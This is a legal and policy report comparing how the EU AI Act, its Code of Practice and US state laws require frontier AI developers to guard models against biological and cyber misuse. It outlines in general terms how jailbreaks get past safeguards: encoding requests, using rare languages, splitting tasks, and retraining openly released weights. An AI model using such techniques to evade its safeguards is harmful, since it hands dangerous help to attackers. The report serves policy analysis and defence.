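# Legal duties to safeguard advanced AI models against misuse in EU, California and New York law

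## Misuse safeguards and the ways a law can require them

A misuse safeguard is a measure that makes it harder for a person to get dangerous help from an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use safeguards mainly against people seeking help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks. Until recently, these companies decided for themselves which safeguards to add and how much to disclose about them. Three laws now affect those decisions: the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which a voluntary Code of Practice supplements; California's SB 53 of 2025; and New York's RAISE Act of 2025. Such a law can require a company to install a particular safeguard, describe the safeguards it has, follow its own safety plan, or keep the remaining risk below a certain level. Because these requirements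 are separate, a company can meet one and breach another with the same product.

The worry about biology rests partly on experiments. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied non-experts writing laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those who used advanced models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) compared with those who had only the internet, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025. Writing a protocol is only one step towards a weapon, because someone must still carry it out in a laboratory. Several developers also added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

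### What each safeguard does

The earliest safeguard is to remove dangerous material from the enormous collection of text a model learns from. Before training begins, developers search the text with keyword lists and classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, and remove documents on subjects such as weapons production. But the same pages on pathogens that might help an attacker also teach a model to assist with vaccines, and a model can piece together a dangerous ability from harmless sources. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), an account by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, of its members' practice, gives both as reasons not to rely on data filtering alone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds the difficulties of cost, filtering errors and the many languages of the internet. A user can also paste the missing knowledge into the conversation.

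Refusal training takes place after the model has acquired its knowledge. The developer shows the model examples of dangerous requests and suitable refusals, then rewards it for answers that human or AI raters prefer. The model learns to decline dangerous requests but keeps the knowledge needed to answer them. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets round its safeguards and draws out that knowledge. Attackers have put requests into Morse code or a language that is rare in the training data, or split a dangerous task into steps that each look innocent. Developers respond by training the model on known attacks, but this helps only against similar attacks. One crowdsourcing effort that Bengio and colleagues describe collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Training a model to refuse more may also make it turn away people with ordinary medical questions.

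Filters are programs, separate from the model, that check the user's request before the model answers (input filters) or the answer before the user sees it (output filters). Either kind can block the exchange, even if the model would have complied. Some filters are language models instructed to look for harmful content. Others are smaller models trained for the purpose, or "probes" that look for warning patterns in the main model's internal calculations. Separate input and output filters are now standard for the most advanced models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Filters use computing power and can slow the answer. Stricter settings stop more dangerous requests but also block more harmless ones.

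The word "filter" also covers different arrangements. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares providers' documentation. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, runs safety classifiers on its own servers but has not published a full list of what they block. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, offers "guardrails" in its toolkit for building AI agents, and the customer building the application sets the rules.

Account monitoring uses software to look for suspicious patterns across a user's conversations over time. Human reviewers may examine flagged cases, and the company can close the account or, in severe cases, go to the police. Monitoring can expose an attacker who splits a task into several innocent-looking requests, unless they also use several accounts. It requires keeping records of what people ask, which raises privacy concerns. The software may also flag biosecurity researchers, whose questions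 can look much like an attacker's.

Under vetted access, a developer checks who users are and what they intend to do before giving them access to certain capabilities. It might offer the public a restricted model and give confirmed vaccine researchers a version with fewer limits on discussing pathogens. The developer can also release a model in stages, starting with a small group of users it monitors closely. Vetting excludes some legitimate users along with dangerous ones, and other people can gain access through an approved user's account.

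None of these measures blocks every route to misuse. AISI found universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. But some systems are much harder to break than others. AISI's testers needed forty times as much expert time to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. AISI attributed such differences mostly to how much effort and money a company had spent on its defenses, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. Because any one safeguard can fail, developers layer several, hoping that an attack that beats one will fail against the next. They also have to keep testing them, because a new attack may defeat a defense that worked at release. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore includes a plan for regular reassessment,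 alongside the evidence a developer gathers before release.

Most of these safeguards depend on the developer also withholding the model's weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its answers. A developer that keeps the weights private can run the model on its own servers and sell access. If it publishes them, anyone can download the model and run a copy, and the developer's filters, account monitoring and vetting no longer apply to that copy. The copy keeps its refusal training, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that filtering training data can be ten times more effective against harmful retraining than defenses added after training. In October 2026, however, AISI found that data filtering in openly released protein models was effective but not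 necessarily durable against further training. The developer cannot recall the copies or make their owners install a fix. Theft of private weights would have much the same result.

### Four kinds of legal duty

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by the stage of a firm's work at which the government steps in. Technology-based regulation prescribes equipment or actions, performance-based regulation sets a result, and management-based regulation makes the firm analyze its own hazards and plan for them. The scheme was based on the regulation of food, chemicals and pollution, but it also applies to AI if disclosure is added as a separate category.

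A **design duty** is a legal duty to have a particular, named safeguard, such as the sprinklers required by a building code. An inspector must be able to check that the sprinklers are installed and connected. To check an AI filter, a regulator would need access to the live service or reliable records of how the developer has configured it, because an outsider who receives a refusal may not know whether the filter or the model's own training produced it. Coglianese and Lazer expect technology-based rules to work best where firms are similar and their methods change slowly. AI developers fit that description poorly, and a statute that named today's filters might hold them to an outdated design. If the statute required only that a filter exist, a developer could also comply with an ineffective one.

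A **disclosure duty** is a legal duty to describe safeguards to the public or a regulator. Securities law similarly requires a company that sells shares to the public to issue a prospectus describing its business and risks. The investment may be poor as long as the prospectus describes it honestly. A regulator can easily spot a missing document and can check whether a document covers the required topics, but it needs the underlying test results and internal records to catch a false statement. Publishing a very detailed account of a filter could also help someone defeat it.

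An **outcome duty** is a legal duty to keep risk or harm below some level, by whatever means. Under an emission limit, for example, the factory chooses its own equipment and the regulator measures what leaves the chimney. This method suits AI misuse less well, because an attack may never happen, and a year without one does not show that the safeguards were good. Coglianese and Lazer described the same difficulty with chemical accidents, since no simple laboratory test exists for the safe handling of chemicals. A regulator of AI misuse would have to measure a substitute, such as how long skilled testers take to find a jailbreak. Some developers combine such results with expert estimates of how many attackers exist and how hard they would try. Two competent assessors could reach quite different figures from the same tests.

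An **adherence duty** is a legal duty to follow one's own written plan. After a chemical leak at Bhopal in India killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, US regulators began to require companies that handle dangerous chemicals to work out what could go wrong at each plant and write procedures to guard against it. Federal and state environmental inspectors, who may arrive unannounced, check whether the plan meets the government's criteria and whether the company has followed it. To do this, they need to see the plan, the company's records and what happens on site.

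### Why a company's own plan can fall short

Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management-based regulation where the government can neither measure results cheaply nor prescribe one design for every company. Advanced AI meets both conditions fairly well. The approach uses companies' knowledge of their own systems, but it also lets them write the standard the regulator will judge them by.

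Coglianese and Lazer describe the incentives with a small model. *C* is the cost of making a plan, and *M* is the company's gain or loss from carrying it out, which the company learns only after planning. *P*₁ is the expected penalty for having no plan, and *P*₂ is the expected penalty for having one and ignoring it. A company that considers only its own finances will carry out its plan when *M* > −*P*₂, that is, when following the plan costs less than the expected penalty for ignoring it. It will make a plan when its expected gain from carrying one out, minus *C*, is greater than −*P*₁. Suppose a promised safeguard would cost $10 million, the fine for leaving it out is $20 million, and the chance of detection is one in ten. The expected penalty is then $2 million, so the company saves money by breaking its promise.

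A higher fine or better detection would change that calculation, but it would also give the company a reason to promise less. Coglianese and Lazer argue that if regulators cannot judge the planning itself, companies will probably write the plans that cost them least. An adherence duty requires little of a developer that promises "appropriate" filters, but it places a real obligation on one that promises filters able to withstand a stated amount of expert attack. The regulator therefore has to be able to assess the quality of a plan as well as whether the company follows it.

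Some planning laws don't require companies to follow their plans. Massachusetts requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to look for ways to use less, but not to act on what they find. In one survey, about 80 percent of facilities still reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. But using fewer chemicals often saves money, while misuse safeguards add costs and sometimes annoy paying customers, so there is less reason to expect AI developers to carry out their plans without being required to.

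US food safety rules show how hard enforcement can be even when the law requires both planning and action. Federal rules from the 1990s required processors to identify where food could become contaminated and to control those points. Inspectors visited fish processors only once a year, and on about half of the visits the production line they had chosen was not running, so they could check only the paperwork. Three years after the rules took effect, most fish processors' plans still did not comply. Meat plants had inspectors on site continuously, yet in-depth reviews of 47 plants found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete. The inspectors could see whether a plant followed its plan but often lacked the training to recognize what the plan had left out.

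The food rules may still have helped. *Salmonella* in meat and poultry fell by roughly 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product, though Coglianese and Lazer caution that the before-and-after figures do not control for other causes. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, concluded that such methods can bring improvements, but not reliably enough to be the main tool of environmental protection. Regulators often combine them with other tools, as the US Department of Agriculture did when it backed its planning rules for meat with limits on bacteria. An AI law can likewise contain several of the four duties, so each provision must be read separately.

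### The example release

This report compares the laws on the same facts, using an invented case called "the example release". In February 2027, a developer with $2 billion in yearly revenue offers a new model in the European Union, California and New York. It trained the model with 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations. That is thirty times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ for models that pose systemic risks, as described by CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University. The developer also exceeds the two state laws' thresholds for large developers, which are 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue.

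Before release, the developer's tests show that the model gives novices substantial help towards a biological weapon, so the developer adds refusal training and an output filter. Two months later, in April 2027, outside researchers report a jailbreak that defeats both safeguards on most of the dangerous requests, though nobody has been harmed.

Four questions about these facts go to each law in turn:

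1. **Must the filter exist?** The developer chose to add one. The question is whether it could lawfully have released the model with refusal training alone, or with neither safeguard.
2. **Must the developer describe it?** A law might require a public account, a confidential report to a regulator, or both, and might accept anything from a single sentence to full test results.
3. **Must it work?** By April the filter is in place and largely ineffective against anyone who knows the jailbreak. That could breach an outcome duty even though no attack has occurred. It could also breach an adherence duty, if the developer's own plan promised a level of protection that the filter no longer gives.
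4. **Who would find out if it did not?** In the example, outsiders discover the failure and choose to report it. Had they kept quiet, the regulator would have depended on the developer's own monitoring, an auditor, an employee willing to speak up, or its own tests.

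## The EU AI Act's duty to mitigate systemic risk

The EU AI Act's most direct duty on misuse safeguards is a clause of Article 55 that requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". Under the Act, a provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. How the clause applies to the example release depends on which models it covers, what counts as a systemic risk and how much mitigation is enough. The text is fairly precise about the models and the risks, but leaves the amount of mitigation open.

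### Which models and risks the Act covers

Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". According to the law firm Steptoe, these are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on a model. The full definition appears in the copy of *Article 55* on a website about the Act run by the Future of Life Institute, an AI-risk nonprofit.

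The risk that a model helps someone develop a biological weapon fits this definition fairly easily, and the words "reasonably foreseeable" mean that no one needs to have been harmed yet. It is less clear that the risk is "specific" to high-impact capabilities, because a provider could argue otherwise if older, weaker models already gave novices the same help.

*Article 51* classifies a general-purpose AI model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates it as equivalent. Because capabilities are hard to measure, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, as the example release's did.

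The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it, so the two weeks can begin before training ends. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 52*, the provider may argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the model stays in the class if its arguments fall short. Commission guidelines of July 2025 require the argument to rest on the model's capabilities, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge (2025). On that reading, a provider could not get a model out of the class by citing a good output filter, because a filter does not change the model's capabilities. If the Commission itself has designated a model, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons.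 The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the class and keep it up to date.

### The dispute over the threshold

The independent experts whom the Commission appointed as chairs and vice-chairs to lead drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter think the 10²⁵ threshold will soon cover far too many models. In a July 2025 statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They had written the chapter on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet the Act's duties on systemic risk, and had repeatedly told so to the AI Office, which is the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models.

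Those estimates count models, and one provider can release many, so they do not show that hundreds of companies will have these duties. The legal argument is stronger. The Act's definition refers to the most advanced models, whose capabilities keep rising, while the threshold is a fixed number. As computing gets cheaper, a company well behind the leaders can train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Act will presume that this model is as capable as the most advanced ones.

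The drafters suggested raising the threshold, adding criteria based on capabilities, or giving providers a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption. They also proposed that the Commission announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the most advanced models. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still contains the original figure. Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, so a model below a higher threshold could still give substantial help with biology. The duties would not cover that model unless its capabilities qualified it anyway or the Commission designated it. Making the presumption easier to contest would avoid some of that risk, because the provider would still have to prove its case.

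### The timetable and the 2026 amendments

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for new models. Providers of models on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Commission could not enforce the duties until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine providers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

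The example model is released in February 2027, so the duties apply and can be enforced from its first day. If the same developer had another model with the same weakness that had been on the market since 2024, the developer would have until August 2027 to make that model comply.

Shortly before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The omnibus is best known for postponing the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the timetable for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, which are a separate category. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no changes to Articles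 51, 52 or 55. The omnibus did change Article 56, which governs codes of practice.

### The four duties of Article 55

Under Article 55(1), a provider must evaluate its model with standardized protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". This includes adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model as a malicious user would, for instance with jailbreaks, and the provider must document the results. The testing should probably cover output filters too, although a provider could read the phrase "of the model" as excluding them because a filter is a separate program. The stated purpose of the testing is to identify and mitigate systemic risks, which a provider can hardly judge without examining the filter. The recitals of the Code's safety chapter support this broader reading, since signatories recognize that assessment should cover the surrounding software where it affects how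 well safeguards work.

Providers must assess and mitigate risks from a model's development, its placing on the market and its use. Because the duty covers use, it includes misuse by customers and continues after release.

Providers must also track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". A jailbreak that has harmed nobody may well not count as a serious incident, so this duty might not oblige the developer in the example to tell the AI Office what the researchers found in April.

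The remaining duty is to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This protects against theft of the model's weights but does not stop a customer from jailbreaking the model.

None of the four duties requires providers to describe their safeguards publicly. *Article 53*, which applies to general-purpose models more widely, requires providers to document their testing process and evaluation results, but they give this documentation to the AI Office only on request. They must also give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. The only document Article 53 requires them to publish is a summary of the training content. Under the Act alone, the developer in the example could keep its filter's design and failure rate from the public.

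### What "mitigate" can require

Article 55 does not mention refusal training, filters, account monitoring or vetted access. It also sets no numerical threshold, such as a maximum probability of an attack or a minimum time that skilled testers should need to find a jailbreak. It therefore imposes no design duty for misuse safeguards and is closer to an outcome duty with no required level specified. In 2025, CSET likewise found it unclear what "assess and mitigate" means in practice.

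EU lawmakers were more specific about another kind of misuse. The omnibus added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, which applies from December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The ban can cover a system not intended for that purpose if its provider has not taken reasonable and adequate safety measures. Recital 12, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives examples, including data cleaning, refusal training, filtering and abuse detection. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, allowing for foreseeable attempts to get round them. The provider must also correct misuse that others report. Recitals explain a law but are not binding, and the listed measures are only examples, but Recital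 12 still gives the provider of an image generator far more guidance than Article 55 gives the provider of a model that can assist with biological weapons.

On the narrowest reading, a provider mitigates a risk if it reduces that risk by any amount, so a crude keyword filter would be enough. The drafting gives this reading some support. The clause on evaluation refers to the state of the art and the clause on cybersecurity to an "adequate level", but the clause on mitigation has no such qualifier. A provider's lawyers could argue that lawmakers omitted one deliberately.

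Other parts of the Act suggest a stricter duty. Providers that do not follow a code or standard must show "adequate" means of compliance, and a token filter would be hard to call adequate against a risk of mass casualties. Article 56 also calls for codes of practice with measures proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks. Although Article 56 governs the content of codes and does not bind providers directly, it would be odd if a company that followed a code owed proportionate mitigation while one that did not owed almost none. The more plausible reading is that mitigation must be proportionate to the danger and adequate when judged against the methods available. The Code also requires signatories to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, which Article 55 does not. The Court of Justice of the European Union could eventually settle what Article 55 requires, since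 it can review any fine the Commission imposes.

In the example, a release with neither refusal training nor a filter would fail even the narrow reading, unless the developer had reduced the risk another way, such as by restricting access. Refusal training alone would satisfy the narrow reading but would be doubtful under the proportionate one, given the developer's own test results and the now-standard use of separate filters for the most advanced models. The April jailbreak also matters more on the proportionate reading. The filter still stops people who do not know the technique, so it reduces the risk somewhat. But because the duty extends to the model's use, the developer could not rely on having had a good filter in February. It would have to repair the filter or limit access, although Article 55 sets no deadline.

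The same duty applies to a developer that publishes its model's weights. Article 53 exempts openly licensed models from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risk, and Article 55 has no exemption for openly licensed models. The developer must therefore mitigate the risk adequately without filters, account monitoring or vetting. If it cannot, the duty seems to rule out publishing the weights, though Article 55 does not say so explicitly.

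### The legal standing of the Code of Practice

The duty is open-ended, so providers have good reason to want official guidance on how to meet it. Article 55(2) lets them rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that a standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that meets one receives a presumption of conformity, so regulators must start by assuming that it complies with the duties the standard covers.

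The Code of Practice does not give signatories a presumption of conformity. Recital 41 of the omnibus states that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant" one, contrary to what CSET wrote in 2025. A signatory can offer its adherence as evidence, which the Commission will presumably give considerable weight. But the Commission could in principle find that a company had followed the Code and still not adequately mitigated a particular risk.

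The omnibus also removed the Commission's power under Article 56 to approve a code through a formal legal act and give it "general validity within the Union", as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the Act's duties, taking account of the opinion of a board of member-state representatives, and publishes the result. Little has changed in practice for signatories, because the Commission and the board had already confirmed the Code as adequate. The Commission can still impose common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. The amendment left some untidy drafting. Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure has gone, and recital 41 cites an article on providers' legal representatives where it presumably means Article 55(2).

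Signing the code therefore offers mostly convenience and some goodwill. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty. Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that they could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The expectation about fines has a basis in the Act, which requires the Commission to consider commitments under a code when it sets the amount.

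A provider that does not sign the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. Article 55 does not prescribe a form for this, so the provider can choose its own methods and safeguards, but it must justify them without relying on the Code. CSET expected the Code to indicate the depth and rigor that the Commission would look for in these cases too, so the Commission may still compare the provider's safeguards with the Code's.

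### Who has signed

Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies had signed the Code when the Commission published its first list in August 2025. In September 2026 the Commission's list contained 21 signatories to the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The total is a poor measure of support for misuse safeguards because the safety chapter applies only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk, so a company with smaller models can sign the whole Code without having to do anything under that chapter.

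xAI, the developer of the Grok models, signed the safety chapter alone and accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", according to TechInformed. It therefore has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright, but for misuse safeguards it stands where the full signatories do. TechInformed also noted that no Chinese company was on the first list, and the prominent Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were still absent in September 2026. The US government objected to the Code as well, accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

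Meta is the most prominent American developer to refuse to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said in July 2025 that the Code created "legal uncertainties" and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Euronews (2025) reported. The open wording of Article 55 partly supports the second complaint. If "mitigate" means less than reducing a risk to an acceptable level, the Code asks for more than the law. But Article 55 still applies to Meta, which must persuade the Commission that its own safeguards are adequate for any model in the systemic-risk class.

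## The EU Code of Practice and the test of acceptable risk

A company that signs the Code of Practice agrees to release a model only if the model's systemic risks are "acceptable", a test that does not appear in Article 55. The Code sets out how to decide whether risks meet that test and requires safeguards that can withstand attack, but it does not define acceptable risk. Each signatory writes its own criteria, justifies them to the AI Office and must then meet them. How well the Code protects against biological misuse therefore depends largely on how strict those criteria are.

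### From a named risk to a risk tier

The procedure starts with a safety framework, a developer's written plan for assessing and reducing severe risks. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory must finish approving the framework internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. Measure 1.2 then requires the signatory to implement the processes and measures in the framework. For example, a signatory that promises in its framework to provide an output filter for dangerous models must provide one.

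The signatory next identifies the risks it must assess. Appendix 1.4 lists four that apply to every signatory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which humans can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. The first includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors", which describes the help the example model gives to novices. Because a signatory must assess this risk regardless, it has largely given up the argument that such help is not "specific" to the most advanced models.

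The list of four risks came out of a dispute over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to matters such as fundamental rights. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls the list a compromise and notes that it barely touches on fundamental rights. Signatories must search separately for other systemic risks, but they have more freedom in how they judge those risks. Risk tiers are compulsory for biological and cyber misuse.

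For each risk, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. One might involve a novice with a basic laboratory who turns to the model whenever an experiment fails. The signatory gathers outside information, such as what competing models can do, and tests its own model. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a label such as "moderate", so it is hard to compare companies' results.

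Appendix 3 sets the standard for the tests. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as skillfully as the attackers in the scenario could. They also need access to a version with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Under the Code, 20 business days is enough time for most tests. Appendix 2 lets a signatory skip some of the work for a model that is no more capable than a "safe reference model", such as one that has been through the full process. It can't do so for a model that is materially more dangerous than its predecessors.

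The signatory then compares the results with its risk tiers. A risk tier is a measurable level of capability or risk, set by the developer, at which stated safeguards become necessary. Suppose a developer sets two tiers for biology. A model reaches the lower tier if novices who use it complete far more of a laboratory protocol than novices who have only the internet. It reaches the higher tier if it helps trained biologists design a pathogen worse than any known one. Measure 4.1 requires at least one tier that the model has not reached, so a developer whose model had reached both would have to add a third.

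A company's framework must describe in general terms the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimate when it expects a model to pass the highest tier reached so far. The company does not have to treat the unreached tier as a point at which it would stop. The tiers must be defined by model capabilities, although a company may add other measures, such as risk estimates. Adding a filter therefore does not normally move a model down a tier, but the company considers the filter when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

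### The safety margin and the decision to release

When a signatory judges whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for error. Measure 4.1 lists three sources of error: the model may become more capable after the assessment, the tests may have missed some of its capabilities, and people may get round the safeguards or disable them.

Suppose a company will accept the biological risk only if skilled testers need at least 100 hours to find a jailbreak that works on most dangerous requests. If its testers need 110 hours, the safeguards pass without a safety margin. A 50 percent margin would raise the requirement to 150 hours, and the company would have to strengthen the safeguards before release. The Code sets no minimum size for the margin, which only has to be "appropriate for the systemic risk".

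AISI's findings on jailbreaks make it hard for a signatory to justify a safety margin that assumes its filter will hold indefinitely. The signatory could instead plan for the filter to fail, by using account monitoring that still works after a jailbreak or by having the means to cut off access quickly.

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Where necessary, it must also hold the model back, restrict it, or withdraw it from the market. This outcome duty is fairly strict in form, since a company can't excuse an unacceptable risk by showing that it tried hard to reduce it. However, the company itself decides what level of risk is acceptable.

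### What Measure 5.1 requires of safeguards

The Code's main rule on misuse safeguards is one sentence in Measure 5.1. Signatories must implement safety mitigations that are "appropriate, including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how they release and distribute the model. The rule's examples of that pressure are jailbreaks and "fine-tuning attacks", in which someone retrains a model to remove its safeguards.

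Under the Code's glossary, whatever follows the word "including" is "the minimum required by the term referred to". A safeguard that is not sufficiently robust therefore cannot be appropriate, even if it works well on users who don't try to get around it.

Measure 5.1 then lists eight kinds of safeguard:

- filtering the training data
- monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs
- training the model to refuse
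- staging access, for instance by limiting it to vetted users
- giving other companies tools to reduce the risk
- techniques that give quantitative guarantees about the model's behavior
- techniques for making networks of AI agents safer
- other emerging methods

This list begins with "Examples of safety mitigations are", and the glossary attaches no minimum to that phrase. A signatory could use none of the eight and still comply if it kept the risk acceptable by other means. Measure 5.1 therefore imposes no design duty. It also does not favor blocking as much as possible, and the Code's recitals encourage methods that reduce biological risk without unduly harming a model's usefulness in medicine.

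The standard that safeguards must meet depends partly on the word "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether a company uses best practice, the state of the art or something newer. Best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best at the time. The state of the art is more demanding and means "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".

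The first recital makes it difficult for a signatory to argue that best practice is always enough for a dangerous model, although the signatory could argue this from the definition alone. Signatories recognize in the recital that appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. A developer whose own tests show that its model gives novices substantial help has not ruled out the risk, so it would need a good reason to use anything less than the most advanced safeguards available.

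These definitions also give industry practice some legal weight. Separate input and output filters, for example, probably count as best practice now. A signatory that relied on refusal training alone would have to explain why it had done less than its competitors. If leading companies replaced filters with something better, the expected safeguard would change without an amendment to the Code.

Commitment 5, which includes Measure 5.1, ties safeguards to the aim of keeping systemic risks acceptable. A safeguard is therefore "sufficiently robust" when, together with the others, it brings the risk within the signatory's own criteria for acceptable risk. The Code does not state how many hours of expert attack a filter should withstand or what share of dangerous requests it should stop.

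The Code is more specific about testing. Under Appendix 3.3, the more a company's decision to release a model depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it must test that safeguard, including under attack. Testers must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anyone has got round it, and how likely it is to become less effective. A company that calls its risk acceptable only because of an output filter must therefore test that filter in depth, with state-of-the-art techniques. A few hundred plainly worded requests would not be enough. Lighter testing would do if the model could not give novices real help even without the filter.

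### Why the security rules are stricter

The Code is much more prescriptive about preventing theft of a model's weights. Appendix 4 lists measures that include multi-factor authentication, a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption with at least 256-bit security, and background checks on staff who may have access. A signatory that leaves out a listed measure must replace it with another that achieves the same objective.

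Under Commitment 6, each signatory sets its own security goal, but the goal must cover insiders and hostile outside groups. The glossary describes such a group as comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. No similar passage describes the person trying to jailbreak a model. Signatories choose the attackers in their misuse scenarios, so one company might test its filter against a curious student while another tests against a funded team of biologists.

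One likely reason for the difference is that cybersecurity has established standards, several of which the drafters cited in earlier versions, while methods for testing AI safeguards are still new. But the drafters could have specified a minimum level of attacker that safeguards against misuse must withstand, without prescribing any safeguard. That would have made "sufficiently" more specific and let the AI Office compare companies' results.

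### Models with published weights

Measure 5.1 is hardest to satisfy for a developer that publishes its model's weights, because most misuse safeguards either do not apply to downloaded copies or are easy to remove from them. Of the safeguards the measure lists, filtering the training data is the most likely to last, though even that is uncertain. The measure also lists keeping the weights private at first, which lets a developer learn from a restricted release before publishing them, a step it can't reverse.

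The remedies in Measure 4.2 are also mostly ineffective once the weights are published, since the developer cannot recall the copies. The developer's safety margin therefore has to allow for attacks not yet invented. The Code probably rules out publishing the weights of a model that gives novices substantial help towards a biological weapon, unless the developer first removes that ability in a way that withstands retraining.

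A developer might reply that its model adds little danger if anyone can already download an equally capable one. Commitment 6 has a similar exemption, under which its security rules do not apply to a model less capable than one already available for download. Commitment 5 has no such exemption. The developer could still raise the point when estimating the risk, because the Code lets it consider other models on the market. But it would have to show that the other model gives as much help with biology in particular, because a model with strong general abilities may have had dangerous material filtered out of its training data.

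### What changed after the third draft

The final text dates from July 2025. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March of that year, differed from it on several points that affect misuse safeguards.

| Subject | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|
| Required risk tier | At least one at which the risk is unacceptable, particularly without suitable safeguards | At least one that the model has not reached |
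| Basis of the tiers | Capabilities, harmful outcomes, expected harm or other measures | Capabilities, with other measures as optional additions |
| Safeguards planned for each tier | As much detail as the science allows | A high-level description |
| Standard for safeguards | Proportionate and state of the art | Appropriate, including sufficiently robust under attack |
| Risk already acceptable | Company considers whether to reduce it further | No such step |
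| Staged release | Best efforts, as necessary | One of eight examples |
| Security | A fixed level, with measures as illustrations | A goal set by the company above a minimum, with listed measures or equivalents |

Most of these changes give companies more freedom over misuse safeguards. The move from detailed plans to high-level descriptions may matter most, because a vague promise is easier to keep than a precise one. The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, also found that the final version had cut back the detail on frameworks in favor of general principles. The firm thought the Commission might be hoping that companies would reach their own consensus.

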